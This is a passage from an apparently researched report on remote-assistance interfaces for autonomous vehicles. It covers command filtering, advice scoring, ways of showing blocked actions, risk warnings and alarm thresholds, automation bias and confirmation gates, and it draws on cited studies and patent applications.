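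Participants' main complaint about the choice of commands was that some were irrelevant. Four did not want to use "U-turn" at the busy junction, because turning round would not get the vehicle into the traffic it had to join. Another said that a vehicle that reroutes at a busy junction is badly designed, since it could meet heavy traffic anywhere. Four people had raised the same objection to the U-turn in the 2024 study, but this is weak confirmation because both papers quote an almost identical remark about the junction and the two groups probably overlap. Tener and Lanir conclude that every suggested command should be able to resolve the situation and that other commands should appear somewhere less prominent.

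A relevant command can still be unclear. Five participants wanted "Progress Slowly" refined, and one asked whether the vehicle would roll forward and stop or move a fixed distance. An operator who chooses it to see round the branch needs to know whether the car will stop before reaching the oncoming lane. Participants suggested that the car move a set distance, or move only while the operator holds the button.

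Tener and Lanir acknowledge that error handling was mostly missing from the prototype. Participants could press only predefined areas, and they could not judge the speed of other vehicles from still images. Each scene came with commands chosen for the true cause of the problem, so nobody had to recover from a menu based on a wrong diagnosis. The study shows that experienced operators accept this way of working and can navigate the screen. It did not test whether they would notice a wrong contextual tab and turn to the full list in time.

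### The TeleOperator Advisor

Software can also leave every action available and recommend one. *Advice Provision in Teleoperation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Trabelsi, Shabat and colleagues, 2023) presents a program that does this, called the TeleOperator Advisor. It advises remote drivers with symbols on the video, such as a green arrow for overtaking, but the calculation behind its advice could also rank the commands in a remote assistance menu.

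In the experiment, the program repeated its calculation every 30 milliseconds. Each calculation begins with an applicability test, which marks each action true or false. An action fails if it is technically impossible, if there is too little time to complete it, or if there is not yet a reason for it. Overtaking, for example, fails until the car has come close to a slower vehicle. The test also takes recent recommendations into account so that the advice does not keep switching between two actions.

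The program then gives each remaining action *a* a score:

score(*a*) = Σ *w*(*g*) × *μ*(*a*, *g*, *ρ*), summed over all goals *g*

A goal might be avoiding a collision or avoiding emergency braking. Each goal has a weight *w*(*g*), between 0 and 1, for its importance, and *μ* estimates how well an action would achieve the goal in the current situation. The program recommends the action with the highest total.

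The parameter *ρ* measures how slow the operator is, from 0 for very quick to 1 for very slow. A reaction test sets its initial value. The program multiplies the usual duration of an action by *ρ* to estimate how long this operator will need, then predicts where the other vehicles will be by that time. After an overtake lasting *t* seconds, it replaces *ρ* with 7/8 *ρ* + 1/8 *t*, so that one unusual overtake does not change the estimate too much. Because an overtake lasts several seconds, *t* would have to be rescaled to keep *ρ* between 0 and 1, but the published formula omits this step.

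In the fallen branch example, suppose, with invented numbers, that the van will reach the branch in 14 seconds and that passing the branch usually takes 20 seconds from the recommendation until the car is back in its lane. For a quick operator with *ρ* = 0.5, the program estimates 10 seconds, which leaves four seconds to spare. For a slower operator with *ρ* = 0.9, it estimates 18 seconds, and the car would meet the van.

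| Action | Avoid a collision (weight 0.6) | Obey traffic rules (weight 0.2) | Avoid delay (weight 0.2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the van to pass | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| Pass on the left, quick operator | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.84 |
| Pass on the left, slower operator | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.42 |
| Turn round and take another route | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.76 |

The program would advise the quick operator to pass and the slower one to wait. If another car had stopped close behind, the applicability test would remove the turn as an option, whatever its score.

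A small change in the weights would reverse the quick operator's result. Shifting 0.05 from delay to collisions would put waiting ahead, by 0.865 to 0.835. Another problem is that a weighted sum lets saved time make up for added danger. Here the car pulls out in front of an oncoming van because waiting scores badly for delay. A risk threshold like the one in Kroop and colleagues' application could remove such an option before scoring. In remote assistance, the car does the driving, so *ρ* should affect only how long the operator takes to answer.

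Trabelsi and colleagues had too little data to estimate the scores, so the program they tested used rules instead of these sums. The rules were intended to pick the action that would have scored highest. One excluded overtaking when the car was less than two seconds from hitting the vehicle ahead. The program still used the operator's parameter to estimate how long an overtake would take.

Twenty-two people, mostly computer science students, drove a simulated car with the arrow keys, always in daylight and good weather. Each completed six tasks with advice and six without. Half the tasks involved overtaking on a highway, and half involved traffic lights that turned red as the car approached. Half the participants did the tasks with advice first, so practice should not explain the differences.

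| Measure | With advice | Without advice | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average red-light crossings | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.005 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 40.8 | 47.6 | 0.014 |
| Collisions in 66 overtaking tasks | 15 | 15 | not given |
| Safety of overtaking, rated 1 to 7 | 4.95 | 4.73 | 0.19 |
| Efficiency of overtaking, rated 1 to 7 | 5.12 | 4.79 | 0.036 |

If the red-light averages are per participant, there were four crossings in total with advice and 18 without. The fall in workload came from lower mental demand, effort and frustration, while time pressure did not change significantly.

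Getting past the branch is more like overtaking, since both involve judging gaps in moving traffic, and the advice on overtaking did not reduce collisions overall. Participants still rated it 4.36 out of 5 for helping them make the right decision. Trabelsi and colleagues suggest that people find advice about a red light easier to follow because they can see the reason for it. They also warn that incorrect advice could increase workload, but the experiment did not test deliberately wrong advice. Participants were also free to ignore the program, so the results apply to recommending an action and do not show whether an interface should remove the others.

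### Greying out, hiding and demoting

A designer still has to decide whether to grey out the actions that the filter rejects, hide them or move them to a second menu.

| Treatment | What it tells the operator | Cost in search time | Reason for the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greying out | The action exists but is unavailable now | She has to look past it | Can appear on or beside the button |
| Leaving off entirely | Nothing | Lowest, if the right action is on the list | Needs a separate message |
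| Demoting | The action is available but the software rates it as less suitable | Low for listed actions, high for the others | None, since the action is not blocked |

In *Optimizing Visual Search and Cursor Movement in Pull-Down Menus*, Francik and Kane compared greying out unavailable items with deleting them. Greying out keeps every item in its usual place but makes people look past items they cannot use. People selected items faster when the unavailable ones were deleted. For a remote operator, the gain is probably small unless the list is long. Resolving a scene at the German Aerospace Center's workplace took half a minute or more on average, and glancing past two or three grey buttons would add little to that.

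Deleting items from a menu also moves the ones that remain. Findlater and Gajos (2009), in *Design Space and Evaluation Challenges of Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces*, note that interfaces that move frequently used items closer should save time, but that the constantly changing layout can slow people down and make them less satisfied. In remote assistance, a changing layout might also cause slips. If "Wait" was at the top for the last ten requests and "Pass on the left" is there now, an operator acting from habit could send the car into the oncoming lane. Keeping "Wait" and "Stop" in fixed positions would reduce that danger, even if the rest of the menu changed.

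Blocking actions can prevent errors. Nielsen's *Progressive Disclosure* describes an experiment with a "training wheels" word processor that blocked advanced functions and showed a message that they were not available when beginners chose them. These beginners learned to type a letter faster than a control group and did better on a comprehension test. The control group spent almost a quarter of its time recovering from errors that the blocked version made impossible. But the experimenters knew in advance which functions a beginner would not need for a letter, whereas a filter for stopped vehicles has to determine which actions to block for each request and can be wrong.

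Uber's command toolbox never displays an unavailable action. Ghorbanian-Matloob and colleagues argue that this saves space and stops operators from choosing such an action by mistake. Hiding the action does save space, but greying it out would prevent the same mistake equally well, because an operator cannot select a grey button either.

A rule of thumb from a designers' mailing list, in *Grayed Out Nav Elements vs. Changing Nav Menu*, is to hide an action that a user in a given role and context can never perform, and to grey out one that might become possible. A screen that followed this rule would omit "Reverse" for a vehicle that cannot reverse, and grey out "Change lane" while another car is alongside. Waymo gives operators only the tools they are certified to use, which fits the first half of the rule.

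Grey buttons also have drawbacks. Another post on the list, *More on Grayed Out Nav Elements vs. Changing Nav Menu*, describes a test of a map website in which people kept clicking a greyed-out map type and became frustrated. Several said the site should not show a map it did not have. This is one practitioner's anecdote, and it differs from remote operation because the map really was unavailable. An operator who keeps pressing a grey "Continue" may have noticed that the "obstacle" is a reflection, so software could treat repeated presses as a hint that the filter is wrong.

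Knowing why an action is blocked would help the operator most. Ignore the Code's *Disabling Inactive Menu Items* (2008), a design blog article, argues that a disabled item should explain why it is disabled and how to enable it. Under a grey "Pass on the left", the screen might show "vehicle approaching", "solid line" or "object in path". If a vehicle is approaching, she waits. If the line is solid, she considers whether the law allows an exception and whether she may approve one. If an object is in the path, she checks the video to see whether it is real. Without an explanation, the button looks the same in all three cases. The article recommends a small label that appears when the mouse pointer rests on the item, but a tablet has no pointer, so the reason would have to be always visible or appear at a touch.

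Demoting an action keeps it available but makes it easier to forget. In *Evaluating Reduced-Functionality Interfaces According to Feature Findability and Awareness*, Findlater and McGrenere (2007) argue that researchers testing a simplified interface should measure whether people can find the hidden features and know they exist, as well as how fast they work. These measures are especially important for a contextual tab that usually shows the right actions. An operator who has resolved hundreds of requests from that tab may no longer remember what the other one contains, and she will need it on an unusual request, when she has the least time to search. Regular practice with the full list would help.

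No published experiment with remote vehicle operators seems to have compared these ways of presenting unavailable actions. In *Introducing ROADS*, 23 participants handled up to four simultaneous requests, but the study compared ways of guiding a car. The case for any of these treatments therefore rests on evidence from office software and websites, and on reasoning. A direct test would need scenes where the filter is right and scenes where it blocks the best action, because the fastest design in the first group could be the worst in the second.

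On present evidence, the most defensible design would hide actions the vehicle can never perform, grey out those that are temporarily blocked and show the reason, and make those that are possible but unlikely to help less prominent.

### When the filter blocks the right action

The main weakness of all these designs, as with the reconstructed scene, is that the filter relies on the software that may have caused the request. In the case of the shuttle that stopped at reflections in a puddle, the software reports an "obstacle", so the menu offers ways around it. The menu also hides "Continue", because the software predicts a collision with something that isn't there.

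"Continue" is the right command when the obstacle is only a reflection. In their 2024 study, Tener and Lanir expected it to be particularly useful when sensors detect imaginary obstacles, but five of their participants were reluctant to use it at the fallen tree. Software that cannot tell a reflection from a tree therefore has no sound basis for deciding whether to offer the command.

Wrongly recommending an action is more dangerous than wrongly blocking one, because it can cause a collision. If the software misses a motorcyclist behind the van, for example, it may put "Pass on the left" at the top of the list. Wrongly blocking an action usually causes a delay, though a car that stands still in the road can also do harm, as happened with the ambulance in Austin.

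How much the weakness matters depends on why the car requests help. At the branch, the car may have perceived everything correctly and need help only because a rule forbids it to cross the line, so its estimate of which manoeuvres are physically possible is reasonably trustworthy. But Kroop and colleagues also list blocked views, misaligned sensors and unidentifiable objects as reasons for a request. In those cases, the data behind the risk estimate are missing or doubtful, yet their filter would still apply its threshold. Loosening the filter and showing the operator a longer list would make more sense when the car reports that it cannot determine what is in front of it.

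She also needs a way round the filter. The simplest is a full list like the one in Tener and Lanir's prototype. It is easy to provide, but it helps only if she suspects that something is missing. It also requires the operations centre to have every command available. If the car sends only its top three options, the list can't include any others.

The operator could instead correct the perception error. In the same prototype, she can select an object and mark it as free space, a static object or a moving one. Uber's toolbox does something similar with its question about the road sign. Once she marks the reflection as free space, the software can recalculate and offer "Continue" automatically. This corrects the cause and keeps obstacle detection working for everything else in the scene, but a wrong label is as dangerous as a wrong command.

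Drawing a path gives the operator more freedom than choosing a command, because nobody needs to have foreseen the situation and named a command for it. It also takes longer, and one operator in the 2025 study objected that a drawn path is fixed while the street keeps changing. Remote driving offers the most freedom. The 17 participants in the 2024 study mentioned taking manual control 72 times, more than any other command. But remote driving brings back the problem of delay, and most companies do not offer it to their operators on the road. One participant in the 2024 study wanted a way to pass unresolved requests to someone else, which would at least give a second person a chance to spot an error.

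Any way to bypass the filter also weakens its protection against the operator's own mistakes. An operator who has overlooked the bend can open the full list and send the command that the software correctly left out. Tener and Lanir would let an operator overrule the car about a shadow but not about a wall, which works only if the software can distinguish a shadow from a wall.

For a false obstacle, correcting the label seems the best of these options. The operator commits to a specific claim about one object, which she can check on the video, and the car does not have to ignore anything else. For a rule such as the solid line, there is no perception error to correct, so she needs a way to approve the exception. In both cases, a grey button with a reason would show her that the action is blocked, whereas a missing button would not.

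Companies could find out how often their filters fail by recording each time an operator chooses an action that wasn't suggested and having a reviewer judge afterwards whether the choice was right. The system that Ghorbanian-Matloob and colleagues describe already logs the chosen action and its outcome, but it would also have to log the actions it left out.

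## Warnings attached to risky actions

An interface can also leave a risky action on the list and attach a warning. The operator can then go ahead without searching a second menu if the software has misjudged the risk, as with the reflection in the puddle. But when the software is right, only the warning discourages her from choosing the action, so she has to notice, understand and believe the warning.

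Designers can attach a warning to an action in several ways. A coloured button or path is the quickest to read but doesn't explain why the action is marked. A number such as "94%" lets operators make finer comparisons, provided they know what it measures. Text can name the hazard, and operators can check a message such as "van arrives in 14 s" against the video. Operators can hear a sound wherever they are looking, but in a shared room their colleagues hear it too. An overlay places the warning on the operator's view of the road, for example by drawing an approaching van's expected path across the car's.

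Colours only help if the operator knows what they mean, and their meanings vary between published designs. In Bogg and Birrell's experiment, a green border meant that a vehicle was moving. In Tener and Lanir's prototype, green marks a completed command. Wolf and colleagues tint the screen green while the vehicle drives itself and blue when it needs a person. *Active Safety System for Semi-Autonomous Teleoperated Vehicles* (Saparia, Schimpe and Ferranti, 2021) uses a green area to show where safety software might steer the car. An operator could easily take a green path to mean that an action is safe, although green doesn't mean that in any of these designs.

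### Waymo's recommendation screen

*User Interface for Recommending Remote Assistance Actions* (Winter and Nihalani, 2025), a European patent application by Waymo, describes a screen that draws proposed manoeuvres on the scene. This design may differ from what Waymo's operators use.

In its main example, a broken-down vehicle in the middle of a junction blocks the car's path. The operator sees the junction, written instructions and two proposed paths. Path A goes round the broken-down vehicle and back to the original route, with 94% confidence and an estimated 15 minutes of extra travel. Path B turns into the other street, with 98% confidence but 25 minutes to the destination. The software can colour the paths by confidence and point out manoeuvres that the car doesn't usually perform, such as a U-turn. It can also apply the filtering described earlier, removing paths below a confidence threshold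 before the operator sees them.

The screen also shows how the car predicts other road users will move. Each prediction can include a likelihood, such as a 90% chance that a nearby vehicle will keep its speed and direction. In the junction example, the car may have requested help because it wrongly predicted that the broken-down vehicle would drive on. The operator sees that predicted movement drawn on the scene and suppresses it. The interface sends the correction to the car, which returns an updated path for her to review. She can also modify a prediction. The application's first claim covers this suppression but not the colour scale.

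Correcting a prediction, like relabelling a false obstacle, leaves the rest of the car's calculation intact, but it can also remove a correct warning. Suppose the car predicts that a parked van will pull out, and the operator wrongly suppresses that prediction. The screen then shows the path past the van with a higher confidence value and a more reassuring colour. This seems to confirm her judgement, but the display changed only because of her correction. The screen should therefore show which values depend on her corrections.

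The application's colour scale, which shows differences in confidence between the proposed paths, could also mislead the operator. If the software stretches the scale from the worst path on the screen to the best, the best of three poor paths will look good. A fixed scale, on which 70% confidence always has the same colour, avoids this.

### Why confidence is not risk

A confidence value estimates how likely an action is to succeed. Risk also depends on what happens if it fails. A simple measure of risk multiplies the probability of each bad outcome by its harm and adds up the results:

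risk = Σ probability(outcome) × harm(outcome)

At the fallen branch, the operator might either creep forward within the lane to see round the bend or pass the branch on the left. The numbers below are invented, and each action can fail in only one way.

| Action | Confidence | If it fails | Harm | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creep forward in the lane | 90% | The car stops and asks for help again | 1 | 0.10 × 1 = 0.1 |
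| Pass on the left | 98% | The car meets the van head-on | 1,000 | 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 |

Of the two actions, passing has the higher confidence but 200 times the risk. Colouring them by confidence on the screen would encourage the operator to choose the more dangerous one.

Waymo's example also leaves unclear what the 94% for Path A measures. It could refer to completing the manoeuvre, avoiding a collision or having understood the scene correctly. An operator who doesn't know which cannot tell whether four percentage points are worth ten minutes of a passenger's time.

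A confidence value reflects only what the software has perceived, so a hazard it has missed does not lower the value. A more useful label would give the chance of success and the consequence of failure separately, such as "98% likely to get past; if not, head-on collision". The operator could then weigh the consequence herself, even if she doubted the percentage.

### Distance markers for remote driving

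When an operator steers remotely, the risk changes with every movement of the wheel and pedals, so designers mark it on the operator's view of the road ahead. Rosenzweig (2021) describes two such markers in *How direct control enables safer teleoperation of autonomous vehicles*. He is the founder and chief executive of Ottopia, which sells a remote operation platform, and his article explains the company's approach.

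The collision avoidance marker shows the distance at which the vehicle will brake by itself, whatever the operator does. The collision warning marker lies further ahead and shows where she should start braking to prevent a collision. The software shifts both markers to allow for the delay of the video, and the warning marker also allows for her reaction time. With speed *v* and braking deceleration *a*, the distance to the warning marker is roughly:

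distance = *v*²/(2*a*) + *v* × video delay + *v* × reaction time

At 30 km/h (8.3 metres per second), a car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 5.8 metres to stop. If the video is 200 milliseconds old, the car has already travelled another 1.7 metres, so the avoidance marker belongs 7.5 metres ahead in the picture. A reaction time of one second adds 8.3 metres and puts the warning marker at 15.8 metres. The brake command also takes time to reach the car, and a delay of 80 milliseconds would add 0.7 metres. Reaction time adds the most distance, and an operator who needs 1.5 seconds would get the warning about four metres too late.

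Rosenzweig argues that the markers match the operator's expectations to what the vehicle will do and make automatic braking less frequent. That is plausible, but he reports no test results.

Saparia and colleagues apply a similar idea to steering. Their software follows the operator's steering angle but can deviate from it within set limits to avoid an obstacle. A green area on the display covers the positions those deviations could lead to, and white tracks show the path the software currently plans. The operator can therefore see how large a correction might be before it happens. The vehicle could still leave the green area, because the software can exceed the steering limits at a high penalty in its calculation. Without this option, it might find no solution. The researchers tested the system in a simulation where another program replaced the human operator, so it remains unknown whether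 people would understand the display.

An operator who only chooses a manoeuvre does not need a braking marker. A useful equivalent at the branch would be a line marking the last point where the car could still drop back into its own lane.

### Sound, icon or vibration

*Multimodal Warnings in Remote Operation* (Kallioniemi, Burova and colleagues, 2021) compared ways of warning a remote driver about a slippery road. Twenty-four people, 17 of them with a truck licence, drove a simulated armoured vehicle along forest roads under eight conditions. The baseline had a camera view, engine sound and ordinary vibration. The other seven added a warning sound, an animated icon, a distinct vibration or some combination of these. Each drive had six slippery stretches, two of them without visible mud, and two muddy stretches that were not slippery. The warnings grew stronger when the wheels actually slipped.

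The researchers recorded whether participants eased off the accelerator in the first two seconds of a slip, and used a statistical model to estimate how likely participants were to ease off in each condition.

| Added warning | Probability of easing off |
|---|---|
| None | 0.29 |
| Vibration | 0.41 |
| Sound | 0.45 |
| Icon | 0.45 |
| Sound and vibration | 0.43 |
| Sound and icon | 0.47 |
| Icon and vibration | 0.49 |
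| All three | 0.58 |

Each warning on its own had a statistically significant effect. The estimates for the combinations are much less certain, so the advantage of using all three warnings together may be partly chance. Even with all three, the model predicts no reaction in about four in ten slips. Some participants may have judged that they didn't need to slow down, and the experiment did not measure accidents.

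In interviews, 58% of participants disliked the sound and 8% disliked the icon, yet both had about the same effect on how they used the pedal. The sound alone also caused more frustration than the icon alone. Kallioniemi and colleagues recommend combining an icon with vibration and keeping sound for the most urgent cases. They reason that the icon shows what the problem is, while vibration or sound speeds up the reaction.

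Coventry University reports that people supervising several automated vehicles found too many messages distracting, and suggests sound or voice alerts instead. A sound would save them some reading, but it would also have to identify the vehicle concerned, or they would have to search for it while the danger grew.

### Where to put the warning

Three of the 14 experienced operators who tried Tener and Lanir's prototype said they were so focused on the video that they might miss a warning at the edge of the screen. Wolf and colleagues, however, placed extra information along the top border to keep the video clear. Their experts rated only permanent displays, not short-lived warnings such as low tyre pressure, so the ratings do not show where a warning should go.

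Information that the operator looks up when she needs it, such as battery level, can stay at the edge of the screen. A warning has to reach her when she isn't looking for it, so a good place for it is on the video, close to the hazard. It must not cover the hazard, though. A bright symbol over a van could hide a motorcyclist behind the van. In remote assistance, the button for the risky action is another good place, because the operator normally looks at a button before she presses it. A short text on the "Pass on the left" button would be in view when she decides whether to press it.

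The evidence for this is thin, because only three people gave opinions, the prototype they judged was made of still images, and nobody counted missed warnings. An experiment that tracked operators' eyes while showing the same warning in different positions would be far more informative.

### How many warnings are right

Even when a warning system is accurate, most of its warnings can be false if dangerous actions are rare. Suppose operators choose 10,000 actions, of which 1% are dangerous, and the warning appears on 90% of the dangerous actions and 5% of the safe ones. The system would then give 90 correct warnings and 495 false ones.

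- Of the 100 dangerous actions, 90 get a warning.
- Of the 9,900 safe actions, 495 get a warning.
- Of the 585 warnings in total, 90 are right, which is about 15%.

In general, if *p* is the share of dangerous actions, *h* the share of those that trigger a warning and *f* the share of safe actions that do:

share of warnings that are right = *p* × *h* / (*p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Designers can make the system more or less sensitive by moving its threshold, the risk score above which it warns. Lowering the threshold raises both *h* and *f*. *Is Too Much System Caution Counterproductive?* (2020) describes the same trade-off between misses and false alarms in automatic emergency braking. The table shows the effect of moving the threshold on the 10,000 actions if the risk scores of safe and dangerous actions form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, spaced to give the 90% and 5% above.

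| Threshold | Dangerous actions marked | Safe actions marked | False warnings | Dangerous actions missed | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 10% | 990 | 5 | 9% |
| Original | 90% | 5% | 495 | 10 | 15% |
| High | 73% | 1% | 99 | 27 | 42% |
| Very high | 43% | 0.1% | 10 | 57 | 81% |

For four out of five warnings to be right, the system has to miss more than half the dangerous actions. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Better sensors or software would separate the two curves further and improve both figures.

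Warnings can be worthwhile even when few of them are correct. If each of the 495 false warnings takes five seconds, they take about 41 minutes in total, which is a small loss if the 90 correct ones prevent collisions. The benefit shrinks if operators stop paying attention. Suppose they heed half the warnings at the low threshold and 80% at the high one. Warnings then stop about 48 dangerous actions at the low threshold and about 58 at the high one, although the low threshold marks more of them.

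Warnings look less accurate when a filter has already removed the most obviously dangerous actions. If only one in 1,000 of the remaining actions is dangerous, the original warning is right less than 2% of the time when it appears. It will probably also catch fewer than 90% of the dangerous actions, since the filter missed them too. A company that uses both protections should therefore set the warning threshold using the actions that remain after filtering.

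### Repeated warnings

Operators can stop responding to warnings for two reasons, which call for different remedies. They may have learned that most warnings are false, in which case raising the threshold for warnings or improving the software should help. Or they may have become habituated, having seen a warning so often that it draws less of their attention even when it is accurate. Showing it less often or changing its appearance might then work better.

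*Deciding with the machine*, a commentary on nursing, describes a nurse who has seen dozens of false sepsis alerts over several weeks. When the third alert of the night appears for a patient she considers stable, she dismisses it by reflex. The scene is plausible, but it is an illustration and is not backed by trial data.

No controlled study appears to have measured habituation to warnings among remote vehicle operators. Participants in Kallioniemi and colleagues' experiment drove for a single session, and the experimenters told them before each drive which warnings to expect. The researchers mention that the warnings were new to the participants and might take some getting used to. Bogg and Birrell's participants watched vehicles for a total of one hour. A working operator might see more warnings in a week than either group saw in its whole experiment.

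A proper test would follow two groups of operators over many shifts. Both would see warnings equally often, but the warnings would be mostly correct for one group and mostly false for the other. Each group would occasionally face a real danger in a simulated request. If both groups responded less over time, habituation would be the likely cause. If only the group with mostly false warnings did, the warnings' accuracy would matter more.

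### When no warning appears

A warning system also changes how people treat the actions it leaves unmarked. In the calculation above, 9,415 actions carry no warning, and ten of them are dangerous. An operator who trusts unmarked actions will be right about 940 times for each time she is wrong. This gives her good reason to trust them but very little practice at spotting the dangerous ones.

The clearest numbers come from a medical study, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, in which participants worked through prescribing scenarios with or without software that warned of errors. Correct software reduced prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect software increased them by 86.6%. When the software failed to warn, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people who had no software. This happened at every level of task difficulty, and most of the missed errors were serious.

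Incorrect software caused participants to miss problems because no alert appeared (omission errors) and to act on false alerts (commission errors). Omission errors were clearly more common only in simple tasks with interruptions, where the difference was 19.8% (p = 0.001). That condition resembles remote assistance, where most requests are simple and operators switch between vehicles.

If both percentages refer to the same baseline, the software reduces errors overall as long as it is wrong in fewer than about 40% of cases, so the prescribing results are not an argument against warnings. They show that the harm occurs in the cases the software misses, which an average can easily hide.

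Remote operators may be less prone to automation bias than many research participants. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had little knowledge of the task and no stake in it. All four studies that did not find the bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work, and studies that did find it under similar conditions had much weaker evidence. Trained operators have expertise and a stake in the outcome, but a long shift of routine requests could still make them careless, and short experiments with experts would not reveal that.

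*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they viewed AI more favourably. In Waymo's design, correcting a predicted movement should therefore take no more effort than accepting the path based on it.

Evidence is mixed on whether time pressure worsens the bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI, cites some experiments that found more reliance on automation under time pressure and others that found less. The study also describes a precise way to measure the bias: recording a person's judgement before the software's advice appears, then counting how often wrong advice replaces a correct judgement. An experimenter could ask remote operators whether "Pass on the left" is safe,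 show them a false "no hazard found" and ask again. To measure the effect of a missing warning, the experiment would also need a group without any warning system, as in the prescribing study.

The missing amber border in Bogg and Birrell's experiment had the opposite effect, probably because participants expected the border on every long stop. Prescribers expect an alert only when something is wrong, so a missing alert looks normal to them. An action button without a warning looks normal to a remote operator for the same reason.

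An interface can show what the software was able to check, so that a missing warning is less reassuring. If a bend hides the oncoming lane, "Pass on the left" should carry the text "oncoming lane not visible" instead of no mark. The operator would then not mistake a check that the software could not make for one that found no danger. The text would not help if the software failed to detect a motorcyclist in plain view.

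## Extra confirmation before a risky action

With a confirmation gate, software holds back a command until the operator completes an extra step, such as a second click. The gate is harder to ignore than a warning on a button, because an operator can press the button without reading the warning. The gate also delays operators who chose correctly, and the car stands in the road while they complete the step. Designers therefore have to decide which actions justify a gate and what the extra step should be.

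Most gates are soft stops, which the operator can override by completing an extra step. With a hard stop, she cannot send the action at all.

### Forms of gate

| Form | What happens before or while the car acts | Error it suits best | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm button | The operator clicks a second time | Pressing the wrong button | The second click can become a habit |
| Re-entry | She enters a key fact, such as the car's number | Answering for the wrong car, or misreading the scene | Takes several seconds |
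| Forced look | She opens a certain camera view before the button works | Overlooking something visible in that view | She can open the view without studying it |
| Second person | A colleague approves the action | A mistake the colleague doesn't share | Occupies two people |
| Restriction to certain staff | Only certified operators get the action | Errors from lack of training | Fewer people can answer |
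| Speed cap | The car carries out the action slowly | None, but errors do less harm | The car spends longer in the road |
| Approval in stages | She approves one stretch of the route at a time | Relying on an outdated view of the scene | The car may stop in a bad place |

Companies also manage these risky actions by restricting them to certified operators and capping speed. Neither measure adds a step for a certified operator, so strictly speaking they are not gates, but companies have disclosed more about them than about confirmation steps.

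When an operator confirms a command by re-entering a fact, the choice of fact determines which errors the confirmation step can catch. Typing the car's number shows that she has the right car in mind, but not that she has checked the street. If she has to enter the number of vehicles in the oncoming lane, she must look at the lane, and software can compare her answer with what the car has detected. The command should wait if the two differ. If she enters "none" and the car has detected a van, she has probably overlooked it, and if she enters "one" and the car has detected nothing, the car may have missed something.

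Requiring the operator to look at a view is quicker, but software can only detect that the view is open. An eye tracker like the one used for Graf's camera-prediction software could detect whether the operator looked at the oncoming lane, though people can look straight at a hazard without recognising it.

Hospitals require a second person to check some medicines. *Physician Order Entry Or Nurse Order Entry* describes an Iranian hospital where a nurse countersigned every order a doctor entered, partly to catch typing errors and wrong choices from drop-down menus. For *Barriers and Facilitators for Medication Safety in Emergency Care*, researchers interviewed 15 designated checkers and 11 nurses about independent double checks of high-risk drugs. They identified 15 factors that helped the checks and 16 that hindered them, and concluded that a distraction-free zone would help.

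A second operator's check helps most when the two operators make different errors. If each misses 10% of hazards and their misses are unrelated, both miss only 1%. But if half of the hazards each one misses are invisible on the video, perhaps because a bend hides them, both operators always miss that 5%, and together they miss about 5.3% of all hazards. The second operator would also need to judge the scene before seeing the first operator's choice, or she may simply agree with it.

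### Why a confirm button catches slips better than mistakes

When the operator presses "Pass on the left", a confirmation box might ask "Cross into the oncoming lane?" If she pressed the button by accident, she has a good chance of noticing, because the question doesn't match what she meant to do. But if she meant to pass and overlooked a bend in the road, the question only repeats her intention. To correct that kind of mistake, the box has to give her information she lacked or make her look again.

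Some slips also get through the confirmation step. An operator who has confirmed hundreds of routine choices may click the action and then the confirm button in one movement, especially if the button appears under the mouse pointer. Placing the button elsewhere helps, as does labelling it "Cross solid line" instead of "OK". Moving it to a new position each time would break the habit more thoroughly but would also bring back the problem with changing menus.

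A generic prompt also fails when the operator picks the right action for the wrong car. "Cross into the oncoming lane?" looks correct to her because she wants a car to cross. The prompt has to identify the car, preferably with a picture of the street it is on, since two fleet numbers can differ by a single digit.

### Waymo's design for approving U-turns and reversing

*Methods and Systems for using Remote Assistance to Maneuver an Autonomous Vehicle* (Sucan, Herbach and Winter, 2022) describes a car that may not make certain manoeuvres without an operator's approval. Waymo filed this patent application in September 2020, but it doesn't show whether the company's operators use such a system. The claims name U-turns and reversing, and the description adds driving over a median and temporarily shrinking the safety buffer, the clear space that the car normally keeps around itself.

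In the main example, a car has stopped at a junction where traffic cones and an open manhole block the way ahead. It might wait 60 seconds in case the obstruction clears, or less if another vehicle is waiting behind. It then works out three possible routes, one with a U-turn, and sends them with its request for help.

The operator sees the routes drawn over a picture of the junction, and the screen can add several kinds of information:

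- A label such as "U-turn here" marks a manoeuvre, and the screen may reserve these labels for manoeuvres that need approval.
- A separate mark shows that the car would have to reduce its safety buffer.
- A score summarises each route. It falls if the route includes difficult manoeuvres, breaks road rules, takes longer, strays further from the original path or needs a smaller buffer.

The remote operator can select a route, change its path or speed, or draw her own. Sucan and colleagues warn that reviewing four or more options may take too long. In one variant, the car sends only its best route for confirmation, which is faster but leaves her nothing to compare it with. That could encourage automation bias, since she can agree with one click but would have to design an alternative if she disagreed.

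The score is the weakest part of the display. The claims describe it as representing difficulty, yet a *lower* score means a harder route, so an operator could easily read it backwards. As with the TeleOperator Advisor's score, a route's convenience can also offset its danger. The application mentions driving on the opposite side of the road as one way round the manhole, and such a route could outscore a safe detour because it is shorter. The labels are more useful because they show the operator what to check. "U-turn here" should prompt her to look for traffic from both directions, and the buffer mark for people close to the path.

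In the main claim, the operator's selection is enough for the computer to transmit the instruction. The car cannot make a U-turn without her approval, but she could approve one by mistake if she clicked the third route when she meant to click the first. Catching that error would require a confirmation step between her selection and the transmission.

*System and Method for Updating Vehicle Operation Based on Remote Intervention* (Chen, 2020), a patent application by the ride-hailing company DiDi, describes a simpler form of approval. The vehicle sends a "decision confirmation" request, for example for permission to cross a solid line into another lane. It combines the answer with its own sensor data and may still stay where it is. AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* gives a similar example from an industry consortium, in which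 a vehicle asks an operator to confirm that it may follow temporary markings onto the shoulder at a construction site.

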